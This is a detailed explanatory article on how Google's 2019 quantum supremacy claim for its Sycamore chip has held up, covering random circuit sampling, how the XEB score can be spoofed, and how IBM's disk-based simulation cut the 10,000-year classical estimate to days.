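# How Quantum Advantage Claims on Purpose-Built Benchmarks Erode, and What That Teaches About Judging AI Capability Claims

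## The task, the chip and the 2019 claim

Quantum advantage, formerly called quantum supremacy, means a quantum computer doing a defined task faster than any known method on an ordinary (classical) computer. Google announced the first case on 23 October 2019, saying its Sycamore chip had finished in 200 seconds a calculation that it estimated would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* reports that by 2024 a cluster of 1,432 graphics processors had done the same job about seven times faster than the chip. Google's 10,000-year estimate no longer holds, though its 200-second measurement does. How the estimate failed is relevant to any announcement, in artificial intelligence or elsewhere, that compares a new machine's measured result with a guess about what older methods can do.

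### Qubits, gates and bitstrings

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, is a physical system with two levels, labelled 0 and 1, whose state can be a blend of both. Each qubit in Sycamore is a small superconducting circuit. Two complex numbers called amplitudes describe the blend, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of that result.

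Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11) and so need four amplitudes. Three qubits need eight, and n qubits need 2^n, one for every string of n zeros and ones. For 53 qubits, that is about nine quadrillion amplitudes. If the qubits never interacted, two numbers per qubit would be enough. Entanglement, a kind of correlation between qubits that has no classical counterpart, makes that shorter description impossible. In *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, the physicist John Preskill (2012) describes a hundred-page quantum book. Someone who reads ten of its pages learns almost nothing, because nearly all the content lies in the correlations between pages.

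A gate is a brief, controlled operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes. A circuit is a sequence of gates arranged in layers, or cycles, with many gates running at the same time in each. The number of layers is the circuit's depth. At the end, the machine measures every qubit and returns one bitstring, such as 0000101 for seven qubits. This measurement doesn't reveal the amplitudes, so learning more about the final state requires running the whole circuit again and collecting another bitstring.

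### Random circuit sampling

In random circuit sampling, the input is a description of a randomly chosen circuit, and the qubits all start at 0. The output is a long list of bitstrings, each sampled with the probability the circuit gives it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Scott's Supreme Quantum Supremacy FAQ!* that, unlike factoring, the task has no single right answer. With 53 qubits, there are so many possible strings that a working device will almost never return the same one twice.

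The strings are not equally likely, though. A circuit reaches each string along many paths at once, and their amplitudes reinforce each other for some strings and cancel for others, much as laser light scattered off a rough wall makes bright and dark speckles. A device that runs the circuit properly produces the more likely strings more often than random guessing would.

The Google team's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) describes each cycle of the circuit. First, every qubit gets a single-qubit gate picked at random from a set of three, excluding the one it got in the previous cycle. Then two-qubit gates join pairs of neighbours on the chip's grid, in patterns that rotate in a fixed order so that a qubit interacts with different neighbours in different cycles. After the last cycle, every qubit gets one more single-qubit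 gate and is then measured. A circuit with 53 qubits and 20 cycles has 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates.

Both ingredients are necessary. Single-qubit gates alone would leave 53 separate qubits, each of which a laptop could simulate, so the circuit also needs two-qubit gates to entangle the qubits across the chip. Those gates aren't enough without variety. LaRose (2024) notes in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* that classical computers can efficiently simulate any circuit that uses only Clifford gates, a family with a convenient mathematical structure. Choosing gates at random from a set that includes non-Clifford gates removes the regularities a simulator could exploit.

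Google's engineers also ordered the two-qubit patterns so that entanglement created along the chip's most convenient dividing line would move quickly into the interior, which makes the circuit harder to simulate by cutting the chip in two. They changed the two-qubit gate as well. Aaronson's *Quantum supremacy*, a post from the week of the announcement, explains that the new gate had no known benefit for any application. With certain simulation methods, however, the running time grows as 4 to the power of the number of such gates, compared with 2 to that power for the old gate. Aaronson rightly considers this fair. It also makes random circuit sampling an unusually clear example of a purpose-built benchmark, a task chosen because it shows a system's strength and not because anyone needs the answer. The designers made the task harder for the simulators they had in mind, but the change of gate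 had no effect on the method that IBM proposed that same month.

### Why anyone wanted a useless calculation

Preskill coined "quantum supremacy" for the point where quantum computers can do things that classical ones can't, useful or not, as he recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Why I Called It ‘Quantum Supremacy’* (2019). In 2012 it was an open question whether controlling large quantum systems was merely very hard, and might take a few decades, or so hard that it might take centuries or never happen. Some sceptics, including the mathematician Gil Kalai, predicted failure for fundamental reasons. One clear success on any task would count against that prediction and against the extended Church-Turing thesis, the principle that a classical computer can efficiently imitate any reasonable physical computation. A practical use for the task would not strengthen that evidence. Aaronson compares such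 a demonstration to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which was not useful in itself either.

Factoring large numbers would have been the more natural demonstration. Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer do it quickly, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. But breaking the codes that rely on factoring would take several thousand error-corrected qubits, which could mean millions of physical ones, and the machines of 2019 had 50 to 100 qubits and no error correction. Researchers therefore looked for a task that a small, noisy chip could do and a classical machine could not. Barbara Terhal and David DiVincenzo had suggested sampling problems in 2002. In December 2015 Aaronson started an email thread that compared three candidates, and the participants soon settled on random circuits as the best from an engineering standpoint. The theory behind them was not yet satisfactory,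 but the participants thought they could fix that later. Google's group had been considering random circuits since February of that year. Neill and Roushan (2017), in *A blueprint for demonstrating quantum supremacy with superconducting qubits*, then tried the approach with nine qubits.

The task suited the hardware closely. It needs gates only between neighbouring qubits on a flat grid, which a superconducting chip provides, and it works with a short circuit, which helps because every gate may introduce an error. At around 50 qubits, a large classical cluster can still check the output with weeks of work, but at 100 qubits, according to Aaronson, all the computers on Earth could not. The task was also useful to engineers. *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* (Martinis and Boixo, 2019), Google's statement on the day of the claim, says the team picked a benchmark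 that fails if a single component is not good enough.

### Grounds for expecting classical difficulty

Theory partly supports the claim that random circuits are hard to simulate classically. Bouland and colleagues, in *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling* (2018), proved that computing the output probabilities of a typical random circuit is as hard as computing them for the worst possible circuit. This makes the problem #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are individually easy to check. The result rules out the possibility that most randomly drawn circuits are easy ones. Earlier, Aaronson and Lijie Chen, in *Complexity-Theoretic Foundations of Quantum Supremacy Experiments* (2016), had analyzed a statistical test for the experiment's output. From an unproven assumption about the hardness of random circuits,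 they showed that no classical algorithm can pass the test in polynomial time (a time that grows as a fixed power of the number of qubits), while samples from the quantum device do pass.

The hardness argument rests on idealisations. *Boundaries of quantum supremacy via random circuit sampling* (2020) makes clear that the proof that typical circuits are as hard as the worst covers only exact calculation. Beyond that, the field relies on standard conjectures. *Quantum supremacy and random circuits* (2019) extends the hardness proof to estimates with some error. A real chip, though, produces very noisy samples, so a classical rival needs only to match those. All the hardness proofs depend on unproven assumptions, because theorists have not settled much more basic questions about which problems have fast algorithms.

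The most important idealisation for judging the headline is that these results are asymptotic. They describe how fast classical computing time grows as circuits get larger, not how long any particular circuit takes. The growth could be exponential, as the theorists expect, and simulating a 53-qubit circuit could still take ten thousand years, three days or one minute. Aaronson was relaxed about this in October 2019, writing that if somebody found a way to fake Google's result in milliseconds, another 10, 20 or 30 qubits would put it out of reach again. That is a good answer to the question of whether quantum computers differ in principle from classical ones, but it doesn't defend the number in the announcement.

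### What Google claimed

Google ran random circuits of 20 cycles on 53 of Sycamore's 54 qubits, because one was broken, and collected one million bitstrings in 200 seconds. The team put the fidelity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how close the device's state comes to the intended one, at about 0.002. It put the classical baseline, the best time known for an ordinary computer on the same task, at 10,000 years on Summit, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Dividing that by Sycamore's 200 seconds gives a headline ratio of about 1.6 billion.

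That ratio compares a measured time with an estimated one, and it is meaningful only if a test score shows that the chip did the task. The two times and the score rest on different kinds of evidence, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The quantum time is the most reliable figure, since somebody ran the machine and timed it. People can only dispute which steps the timing should include. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) describes a run of a 78-qubit circuit on a machine open to the public through the cloud. Drawing a million strings took 22 seconds, but the full experiment with its checks used about nine minutes of processor time. That difference, a factor of about 25, hardly matters when the ratio of classical to quantum time is in the billions.

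The 10,000 years was an estimate of how long one simulation method would take on one machine, and nobody ran the simulation. The figure was therefore at most an upper bound on the time the best classical method would need, and untried methods could only lower it. Richard Lipton and Ken Regan explain in *Quantum Supremacy At Last?* (2019) why such estimates are hard to firm up: one would have to run programs for nearly an infeasible time to show that every program running for less than that time must fail. They recall a 1977 magazine column in which the cryptographer Ron Rivest estimated that factoring a 126-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years on the hardware of the day, an estimate that lasted until 1994.

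The third item is the XEB score (for linear cross-entropy benchmark), which measures how far the sampled strings favour those that the ideal circuit makes likely. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect device about 1. Sycamore scored about 0.002 on the hardest circuits, so nearly all of its output was noise, and the team needed a very large number of samples to detect the signal. Calculating the score also requires the ideal probabilities, which for those circuits were supposed to be beyond any classical computer. The team therefore scored easier versions, with some of the two-qubit gates along a line through the chip removed. On circuits small enough to check both ways, the scores for the simplified and full versions agreed closely, with an average ratio of 1.01 and a spread of 5 per cent. The team assumed that they would also agree on the circuits it could not check. Aaronson, who refereed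 the paper for *Nature*, found the assumption entirely plausible, but the lack of direct verification was his biggest complaint. The score could mislead if the assumption were wrong, or if somebody found a way to achieve the same score without performing the task, which is known as spoofing.

IBM's response shows that these items can be disputed separately. Two days before the official announcement (a draft had leaked in September), its researchers argued that Summit could do the job in 2.5 days by using its vast disk storage. They did not dispute the 200 seconds or the score. If they were right, the estimated classical time had fallen by a factor of more than a million, but Sycamore was still more than 1,000 times faster. Newspaper readers could reasonably conclude that Google had been embarrassed, while physicists could reasonably conclude that the milestone was intact.

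The ratio also comes from a single pair of times, so it can't show whether the lead widens as the chips grow. Quantum Frontiers' *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), a series of blog posts, sets three criteria for accepting a claim: the device must solve the task correctly, it must beat the best classical attempt in practice, and its advantage must be scalable.

Few headline numbers in technology are as well documented as this one. Google defined the task precisely enough for anyone to attempt it, published a supplement of more than sixty pages and put the chip's raw output online, where outsiders could later test it. *Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2022) is an outside study devoted to that data and documentation. Rivals also had supercomputers and strong reasons to use them to challenge the claim. Even so, experts still disagree. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026)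 argues that some experiments have achieved quantum advantage, but in its informal poll of people working on quantum computing, fewer than half thought that any had. The 2019 number is useful to forecasters because its date, meaning and outcome are known, so they can trace how far off it was, how long the error took to emerge and which of the number's ingredients caused it.

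## The test score and how it can be reached without doing the task

Google's main evidence that Sycamore had run its circuits, and had not merely tossed 53 coins a million times, was the XEB score. To calculate it, the experimenters take every string the chip returned, work out how likely a noiseless version of the circuit would be to give that string, and average those probabilities. For n qubits the score is

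F = 2^n × (mean ideal probability of the sampled strings) − 1

Random guessing scores 0 on any circuit. There are 2^n possible strings and their probabilities add up to 1, so a randomly chosen string has an ideal probability of 1/2^n on average. The score is that average multiplied by 2^n, minus 1, which is 0.

Google's *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023) derives in its supplement why a perfect device scores about 1. Let x be a string's ideal probability multiplied by 2^n, so that the average string has x = 1. In a deep random circuit, the share of strings near x is proportional to e^(−x), so most strings fall below the average and a few lie several times above it. A perfect device returns each string with probability proportional to its x, so the average x in its output is ∫ x² e^(−x) dx = 2, and the score is 1. If a device works properly only some fraction of the time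 and otherwise returns noise, its score equals that fraction, so physicists use the score to estimate fidelity.

### Outscoring an honest sampler

Suppose a two-qubit circuit gives 00 with probability 0.5, 01 with 0.25, 10 with 0.15 and 11 with 0.10. Honest sampling has a mean ideal probability of 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.345, so it scores 4 × 0.345 − 1 = 0.38, and other strategies score higher. A perfect device need not score 1 here because the exponential law holds only for large circuits.

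| Strategy | Mean ideal probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sample honestly | 0.345 | 0.38 |
| Draw three random strings, print the likeliest | 0.381 | 0.53 |
| Always print 00 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A program that prints 00 forever isn't sampling anything, but it scores more than twice as high as a perfect quantum computer. Barak, Chou and Gao note in *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits* (2020) that the score for repeating the most likely string grows in proportion to the number of qubits, so the gap widens with size. For 53 qubits, the exponential law gives a score of about 36.

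A referee can ban repeated strings, but post-selection is harder to ban. It means calculating the probabilities of more candidate strings than the test requires and keeping only the most likely ones. If a program draws k random candidates for each string it prints, the most likely candidate has an average x of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, and the score is that sum minus 1. The score is 0.5 with two candidates, 1.08 with four and about 6.5 with a thousand.

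Poor simulators gain by the same factor. A simulation with a fidelity of only 0.0003 would score 0.0003 through honest sampling, but keeping the best of a thousand candidates raises that to Sycamore's 0.002. The 2024 simulation on 1,432 graphics processors relied on this principle. Whether it is legitimate depends on whether the task is to sample from the circuit or to reach a given score. The method can reach the score, but its output contains far too many likely strings to count as sampling from the circuit. Google described the task as sampling but offered a score as evidence, so both readings have defenders.

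### Estimating a score that nobody could calculate

Google could not directly score the 20-cycle circuits behind its headline claim, so it scored simplified versions of them and checked those scores against a formula.

The formula multiplies the chances that each component works. Google's average error rates were 0.16 per cent for a single-qubit gate, 0.62 per cent for a two-qubit gate and 3.8 per cent for reading out a qubit. With 1,113 single-qubit gates, 430 two-qubit gates and 53 readouts, the three factors are about 0.17, 0.07 and 0.13, and their product is 0.0015, close to the published 0.002. On 14-cycle circuits that the team could score in full, the formula predicted 0.386 for 12 qubits and the chip scored 0.369. The predicted and actual scores were 0.155 and 0.165 for 22 qubits, and 0.062 and 0.071 for 32.

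A score this small also takes a lot of data to measure. The statistical error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of strings, so the million strings from the 200-second run would leave an uncertainty of 0.001, about half the score. Google collected several million strings from each of ten circuits and reported a score of 0.00224 ± 0.00021.

*Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* recounts an awkward episode in the history of this extrapolation. Until May 2019, the team used a repeating pattern of two-qubit gates, which it tested on circuits of many sizes, from 12 to 53 qubits. Then it discovered a fast classical algorithm for circuits with that pattern. In June it switched to a pattern that was harder to simulate, but ran it only on all 53 qubits. The circuits behind the supremacy claim therefore used a pattern that the team had not tested at the sizes where a full check was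 easy.

### The re-examination of Google's data

Gil Kalai, a mathematician who had predicted that quantum computers would fail, wrote that account with Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham. From 2019 they asked Google for data and tried to reproduce every part of the analysis that an ordinary computer could handle. Google released the strings and circuit descriptions on publication, though some files came later. It supplied its calculated ideal probabilities in stages up to June 2022. It did not supply the error rates of individual gates and declined to share its full calibration software, which it considers proprietary.

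They found the statistical framework "very sound" but questioned what the score meant. On circuits small enough to compare whole distributions, the frequencies of Sycamore's strings did not fit Google's basic noise model, a mixture of the ideal distribution and uniform noise. Their own more detailed model fit only slightly better. They concluded that Google had not achieved the sampling task in the traditional sense. Google replied that its supplement had explicitly not assumed the basic model. This reply adequately defends the score, because the 2023 derivation only requires noise that is unrelated to the ideal probabilities, but it is a weaker defence of calling the result "sampling".

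The formula's accuracy troubled the critics most. Multiplying error rates assumes that errors occur independently, and the critics found it suspicious that a chip with so many interacting parts would behave so simply. Google regards the formula's accuracy as one of the experiment's main discoveries.

They also questioned the calibration. Before the run, engineers adjusted the mathematical description of each gate to match what the hardware did, and without those adjustments the score would have dropped to zero. The score would have meant little if the team had tuned the description on the final output, but Google said the adjustments came from separate runs on one and two qubits. A team at the Jülich Research Center in Germany accidentally showed how much the adjustments mattered when it calculated a lower score than Google for one 39-qubit circuit. Jülich had used a description from a few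 days earlier, before Google improved its parameters.

Better classical algorithms have since settled much of this in Google's favour. In *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits* (2021), Kalachev, Panteleev and Yung used a few graphics processors to calculate exact scores for 53-qubit circuits of up to 16 cycles. The scores matched the formula's predictions. Google had published the strings before anyone could score them, so this was close to a blind test. For the 20-cycle circuits, *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* credits *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* (2022) with confirming the predicted score. Kalai and his co-authors accept these confirmations as strong support and count two replications by the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) as further support. Kalai and Shoham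 returned to the subject in *Analysis of asymmetric errors in NISQ experiments* (2026), which concerns noisy chips without error correction.

So the advances that demolished the 10,000-year estimate also verified the 0.002.

### Cutting the circuit in two

A genuine score is good evidence of quantum advantage only if classical machines can't reach it efficiently. *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (Aaronson and Gunn, 2019) argues that they can't, assuming that no efficient program can estimate the probability of a particular string, such as all zeros, even slightly better than by always answering 1/2^n. The argument also covers noisy circuits.

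Barak, Chou and Gao then showed that a program can score better than random without simulating the full circuit. In a shallow circuit, each output bit depends on only a few input qubits, its "light cone". The program picks output bits whose light cones don't overlap, calculates each one's exact chance of being 0 or 1, and draws those bits with these probabilities. It picks the remaining bits uniformly at random. The calculated bits lift the score above 0. For circuits of depth d with n qubits and light cones of at most L qubits, the expected score is at least (1 + 15^(−d))^(n/L) − 1, with n/L rounded down. At a depth of 20, 15^(−20) is about 3 × 10^(−24), so the method did not threaten Sycamore's result, as Barak and colleagues acknowledged.

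*Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to circuits of realistic depth. The paper's program splits the chip into two halves by replacing the gates between them with pure noise. It then simulates each half separately, which one graphics processor can do in about a second. It post-selects by keeping up to about 10,000 of the most likely strings from each half, and joins left halves to right halves to make as many as 100 million different strings.

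| Chip and circuit | Chip's score | Spoofing score | Ratio | Spoofing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 53 qubits, 20 cycles | 0.00224 | 0.000185 | 8% | 0.6 s |
| USTC, 56 qubits, 20 cycles | 0.000662 | 0.0000818 | 12% | 0.6 s |
| USTC, 60 qubits, 24 cycles | 0.000366 | 0.00000775 | 2% | 1.5 s |

The spoofing scores are averages over random circuits closely modelled on the real ones, with a small change to the single-qubit gates. None of them matches a chip's score, so they don't refute the 2019 experiment. Surprisingly, though, this crude method gets within a factor of about ten.

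The spoofing program scores so well because score and fidelity combine differently. If a chip has two unconnected halves, each with a fidelity and a score of 0.1, the fidelity of the whole is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because both halves must be right at once. The score of the whole is 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.21, because being right about either half earns credit. In a real circuit, the gates between the halves reduce this credit toward zero as the depth grows, but some of it remains at 20 cycles. The program also confines all of its errors to one line, while a chip's errors occur throughout the circuit.

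This undermines Aaronson's assurance that a few dozen more qubits would make the result infeasible to fake again. Extra qubits do defeat programs that simulate the whole circuit. But if the depth and the error rate per gate stay fixed, the chip's score falls exponentially as qubits are added, while the spoofing score generally holds steady or improves. Gao and colleagues found that, on circuits laid out in a line, their program scores higher than any noisy device once the line is long enough. They also argue that their program appears to refute at least some versions of the assumption behind Aaronson and Gunn's result.

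### Whether the whole chip contributes to the score

Google's response was to measure where its score came from. *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* treats a chip as two halves joined by one gate every T cycles. If F is now the fidelity per cycle and d the number of cycles, the score is approximately

F^d + 2 × (1/4)^(d/T) × F^(d/2)

The first term comes from correlations across the whole chip, which persist only if both halves are free of errors. The other term comes from correlations within one half. It shrinks by a factor of four with each gate joining the halves, but it requires only one half to be free of errors.

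With 24 cycles, a joining gate every 12 cycles and a fidelity of 0.9 per cycle, the whole-chip term is 0.080 and the other term is 0.035, so the whole-chip term makes up most of the score. At a fidelity of 0.7 per cycle, the terms are 0.0002 and 0.0017, and the score is ten times the true fidelity. A chip this noisy is open to the kind of spoofing Gao and colleagues devised.

The team deliberately added noise to its chip and saw the changeover in both a chain of qubits and a 16-qubit grid. From simulations of grids of up to 24 qubits, it estimated that the threshold is at least 0.47 errors per cycle for the whole chip. The 67-qubit circuits in the same paper have about 27.5 two-qubit gates per cycle, each with an error rate of 0.55 per cent. That gives roughly 0.15 errors per cycle, well below the threshold. *A sharp phase transition in linear cross-entropy benchmarking* (2023), an independent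 analysis, found the same transition and warned that experimenters who use the score as a proxy for fidelity must know which side of the transition they are on.

Google also estimated the highest score a cut-and-select program could reach on its 70-qubit, 24-cycle circuits. With a million output strings, its formula gives about 10^(−18), compared with 0.002 for the chip. This huge margin is strong evidence that the known attack would fail on these circuits, but it doesn't rule out future attacks. The formula also relies on a decay rate that the team extracted from simulations of easier circuits, and on a choice of gates that makes local correlations fade unusually fast.

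The team also ran a check that needs no ideal probabilities. They ran each circuit forwards and then in reverse, which would return a perfect chip to all zeros, and counted how often the real chip got there. LaRose reports that on the 70-qubit chip the result agreed with the other estimates. Gao and colleagues had themselves expected the score to overstate fidelity by only a few per cent in a device that actually runs the circuit and has independent errors. The disagreement is about whether outsiders can trust the score, which works well as a diagnostic for engineers who know what their machine is doing but badly as proof for people who don't.

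### The frozen-tree claim of July 2026

*Frozen-Tree Sampling Refutes Quantum Advantage of Random Circuit Sampling* (Oh, July 2026) describes a much more sweeping attack, a program that produces 10 million strings for 1,000 qubits in a few seconds on a modest graphics card. The program builds each string one bit at a time by walking down a branching tree. At each fork, it draws the chance of going left from a known statistical distribution, then freezes that value so that later walks use the same odds. The odds are almost even near the root and vary widely near the tips. The strings' probabilities then follow the same exponential law as those of a random circuit.

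However, the program does not use the given circuit. It generates probabilities that have the right general shape. In the two-qubit example, it would assign values like 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 to the four strings in a random order. The right order would score 0.38, and the exact reverse would score −0.30. The average score over all orders is 0.

With 53 qubits, such luck becomes negligible. The tree's probabilities are independent of the circuit's, so the mean ideal probability of its strings is 1/2^n and its expected score is 0, the same as for coin tosses. Scores typically vary from tree to tree by about 1/√(2^53), or 10^(−8). Sycamore's score of 0.002 is about 200,000 times larger. Oh's claim that the XEB score is the same for the frozen tree as for a quantum circuit is true only if the referee scores the tree against its own probabilities.

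The paper partly concedes this by saying that any surviving quantum advantage must lie in the probabilities of the specific circuit, where the task's definition had already placed it. The title therefore claims far more than the result supports. There seems to be no published reply.

Oh's argument is stronger for tests that use the strings alone. One such test in the paper, on 14-qubit data, measures how much the odds vary from fork to fork. The frozen tree gets a perfect 1 and Sycamore levels off at 0.418, so the test ranks a program that ignored the circuit above a chip that ran it. Stilck França and Garcia-Patron, in *A game of quantum advantage*, had already explained why efficient tests are hard to find. They imagine a sceptic who keeps proposing fake distributions and an experimenter who must keep finding tests to expose them. They proved that, for random circuits, an efficient way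 to win this game would also give an efficient way to simulate the circuit, which would destroy the advantage the experimenter wanted to prove. Nobody even knows an efficient way to tell the output of a random circuit from fair coin tosses. A referee for random circuit sampling must therefore either compute the ideal probabilities or rely on extrapolation. IBM's 2026 experiments tried to avoid this choice with a certificate that does not use the XEB score.

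## Where the estimate of 10,000 years came from

Google's engineers arrived at 10,000 years by timing a tiny part of one simulation method on cloud servers and scaling the result up to the whole job. The arithmetic was sound and the estimate was probably about right for that method, but IBM knew of a faster one.

### Running out of memory

The most direct way to simulate a quantum circuit is to store every amplitude and update the whole list after each gate. Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* gives timings for this full-state method. On one large server, a 14-cycle circuit took 111 seconds with 32 qubits, 473 seconds with 34 and 8,213 seconds with 38. Each extra qubit roughly doubled the time, and it also doubles the memory needed. The largest full-state runs simulated 43 qubits and took about an hour on nearly 100,000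 processor cores at the Jülich centre in Germany.

Beyond that, memory becomes an obstacle before time does. Storing the state of 53 qubits takes 18 petabytes even at 2 bytes per amplitude, a very coarse encoding, and the supercomputers of 2019 had less than 3 petabytes of working memory (RAM). According to *What Have Google's Random Quantum Circuit Simulation Experiments Demonstrated about Quantum Supremacy?* (2020), the team switched to a hybrid method for 44 to 53 qubits that uses very little memory but a lot of time.

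The hybrid method cuts the chip into two patches of about 26 qubits each. A small server can hold a patch's full state, so gates inside a patch are easy to simulate. A gate that crosses the cut links the patches, but it can be rewritten as a sum of four terms, each of which acts on the two patches separately. If the program picks one term for every crossing gate, it can simulate each patch on its own. Each such set of choices is called a path, and adding up the results for all the paths gives the exact answer.

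The 20-cycle circuit has 35 crossing gates. Each of the first 31 multiplies the number of paths by 4. The last four simplify to two terms each, so each multiplies it by only 2. The total is 4^31 × 2^4, or about 7 × 10^19 paths.

### The multiplication

Google's program grouped the paths into 4^30 separate jobs. The team ran the first 1,000 jobs on small cloud machines and found that they took 246 seconds each on average, using one processor core. It then assumed a supercomputer with a million cores:

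4^30 jobs × 0.002 × 246 seconds ÷ 1,000,000 cores ≈ 5.7 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 18,000 years

Google reported this as 10,000 years. At its own cloud prices, the job would have cost 3.1 trillion dollars.

The 0.002 in the formula is Sycamore's fidelity, and it reduces the computation a classical simulation needs. Different paths contribute almost unrelated pieces of the final state, so a program that adds up only a fraction F of them produces a state with fidelity of about F. To match Sycamore's 0.2 per cent, the program needs only about one path in 500, which cuts the computation by a factor of about 500. Without that saving, the same arithmetic gives about 9 million years. Google was therefore comparing its noisy chip with a simulation of similarly low fidelity.

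Even after the discount, the 1,000 timed jobs were only about one in two trillion of those required, but the jobs all do much the same work, so the sample gives a good average. The rest of the calculation is less exact. According to the supplement, merging certain groups of gates would make the simulation 16 times faster, which alone would have reduced 10,000 years to about 600. The team had not implemented this and left it out of the estimate.

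### What Summit actually ran

Martinis and Boixo said publicly that the team had "determined" from measurements how long the world's fastest supercomputer would take. Google did use that computer, Summit, but with a different program and on shorter circuits. That program used tensor network contraction, which computes a circuit's output by multiplying together small arrays that represent its gates.

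At 12 cycles, Summit produced about a million strings with a fidelity of 0.5 per cent in 1.29 hours. At 14 cycles, the team ran 128 of 524,288 paths in 43 minutes and estimated from that run that the same output would take 68 days. The team judged the method impractical from 16 cycles on, because fitting the arrays into each node's memory would have required too many paths. It based the 20-cycle figure on the cloud servers and a hypothetical machine with a million cores.

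Over the same range, the hybrid method's estimated running time rises from two hours at 12 cycles to two weeks at 14, four years at 16, 175 years at 18 and 10,000 years at 20. Each additional cycle adds crossing gates, and nearly every crossing gate multiplies the work by four.

### IBM's disks

IBM posted its objection on 21 October 2019, as Hackett (2019) reported for Fortune in *IBM Disputes Google's Leaked 'Quantum Supremacy' Claim*. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) made the technical argument in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*. They proposed going back to the full-state method and storing the state on Summit's hard disks.

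Each of the 2^53 amplitudes is a complex number, which takes 8 (2^3) bytes to store as two 4-byte numbers. Storing all of them takes 2^56 bytes, or 64 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 2^50 bytes, slightly more than a petabyte). Summit had 250 pebibytes of disk.

Disks are far slower than RAM, so the proposed program reads from and writes to them as rarely as possible. It divides the state into 65,536 files of one tebibyte each. It loads 256 of them at a time, applies every gate it can to the qubits whose amplitudes are all in memory, and writes the files back. On the next pass it groups the files differently to reach the remaining qubits. A 20-cycle circuit needs only five transfers of the full state to or from disk. At 2 terabytes per second, each transfer takes about nine hours, and together they account for 74 per cent of the estimated running time of 2.55 days. Most of the rest is communication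 between processors, and the calculation itself takes about four hours.

Unlike Google's hybrid method, IBM's takes about the same time to simulate a gate wherever it sits on the chip, so its running time grows linearly with depth. Going from 14 cycles to 20 raises IBM's estimate from 1.6 days to 2.55, while Google's rises from two weeks to 10,000 years. At 36 cycles, IBM's estimate is still only 6.45 days. The hybrid method is faster for shallow circuits, taking just two hours at 12 cycles. Google had made its circuits deep enough to make the hybrid method impractical, but extra depth adds relatively little running time on a machine that can store the whole state.

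Each extra qubit doubles the storage needed to hold the quantum state. With 54 qubits, IBM's estimate rises to 5.8 days and 128 pebibytes. With 55, the state takes up 256 pebibytes and no longer fits on Summit's disks.

Google's supplement had come close to the same answer. It includes a formula, fitted to the 43-qubit run, for how long the full-state method would take on a million cores. The time is proportional to the number of cycles times n times 2^n, where n is the number of qubits. For 53 qubits and 20 cycles, the formula gives about seven days. The team described this case as unrealistic and hypothetical because no computer had enough RAM. The difference between a week and 10,000 years therefore depended on whether a supercomputer could store the state, and Google had considered storing it only in RAM, not on disk. Aaronson wrote that he didn't know why the team hadn't considered disks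 and that "probably they wish they had".

### A simulation that nobody ran

IBM's figure of 2.5 days was also an estimate. Pednault and colleagues state that they did not carry out the computation. They took processing speeds from an earlier 45-qubit simulation on another supercomputer, scaled them up to Summit, and added transfer rates from published figures and IBM's internal tests. The program had never run at that scale, but IBM's accompanying blog post, *On "quantum supremacy"*, calls 2.5 days a "conservative, worst-case estimate".

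A Google spokesperson told Vice, for *Why IBM Thinks Google Hasn't Achieved 'Quantum Supremacy'*, that new simulation techniques were welcome but that it was crucial to test them on actual supercomputers. The request was reasonable, though Google had not run its own 20-cycle simulation either. According to LaRose, nobody had carried out IBM's plan five years later, and he calls the challenge unsubstantiated. Part of the reason nobody ran it is that it would have occupied nearly all of the world's top supercomputer for days.

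Aaronson saw little reason to doubt IBM's analysis, and its details support him. The plan assumes a disk speed slightly below the reported maximum, and its gate calculations use around a tenth of the processors' peak speed. If the disks had run at half the assumed speed, the job would have taken about four and a half days. Even if IBM had been wrong by a factor of 100, Google's figure would still have been more than 10,000 times too high.

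### What was left of the advantage

The headline ratio depends almost entirely on which classical estimate goes into it. Sycamore's time is 200 seconds throughout.

| Classical method | Estimated time | Basis | Headline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's hybrid, as announced | 10,000 years | 1,000 timed jobs, scaled up | 1.6 billion |
| The same, with the 16-fold saving | about 600 years | Google's estimate of the saving | 100 million |
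| Google's full-state formula, with unlimited memory | about 7 days | Fit to a 43-qubit run | 3,200 |
| IBM's disk method | 2.55 days | Speeds of individual components | 1,100 |

Google stood by its estimate of 10,000 years, according to Nautilus' *Google and IBM Clash Over Milestone Quantum Computing Experiment* (2019), but several experts told the magazine that IBM was probably right. IBM argued that "supremacy" meant doing what classical computers can't, so a task that Summit could finish in 2.5 days did not qualify.

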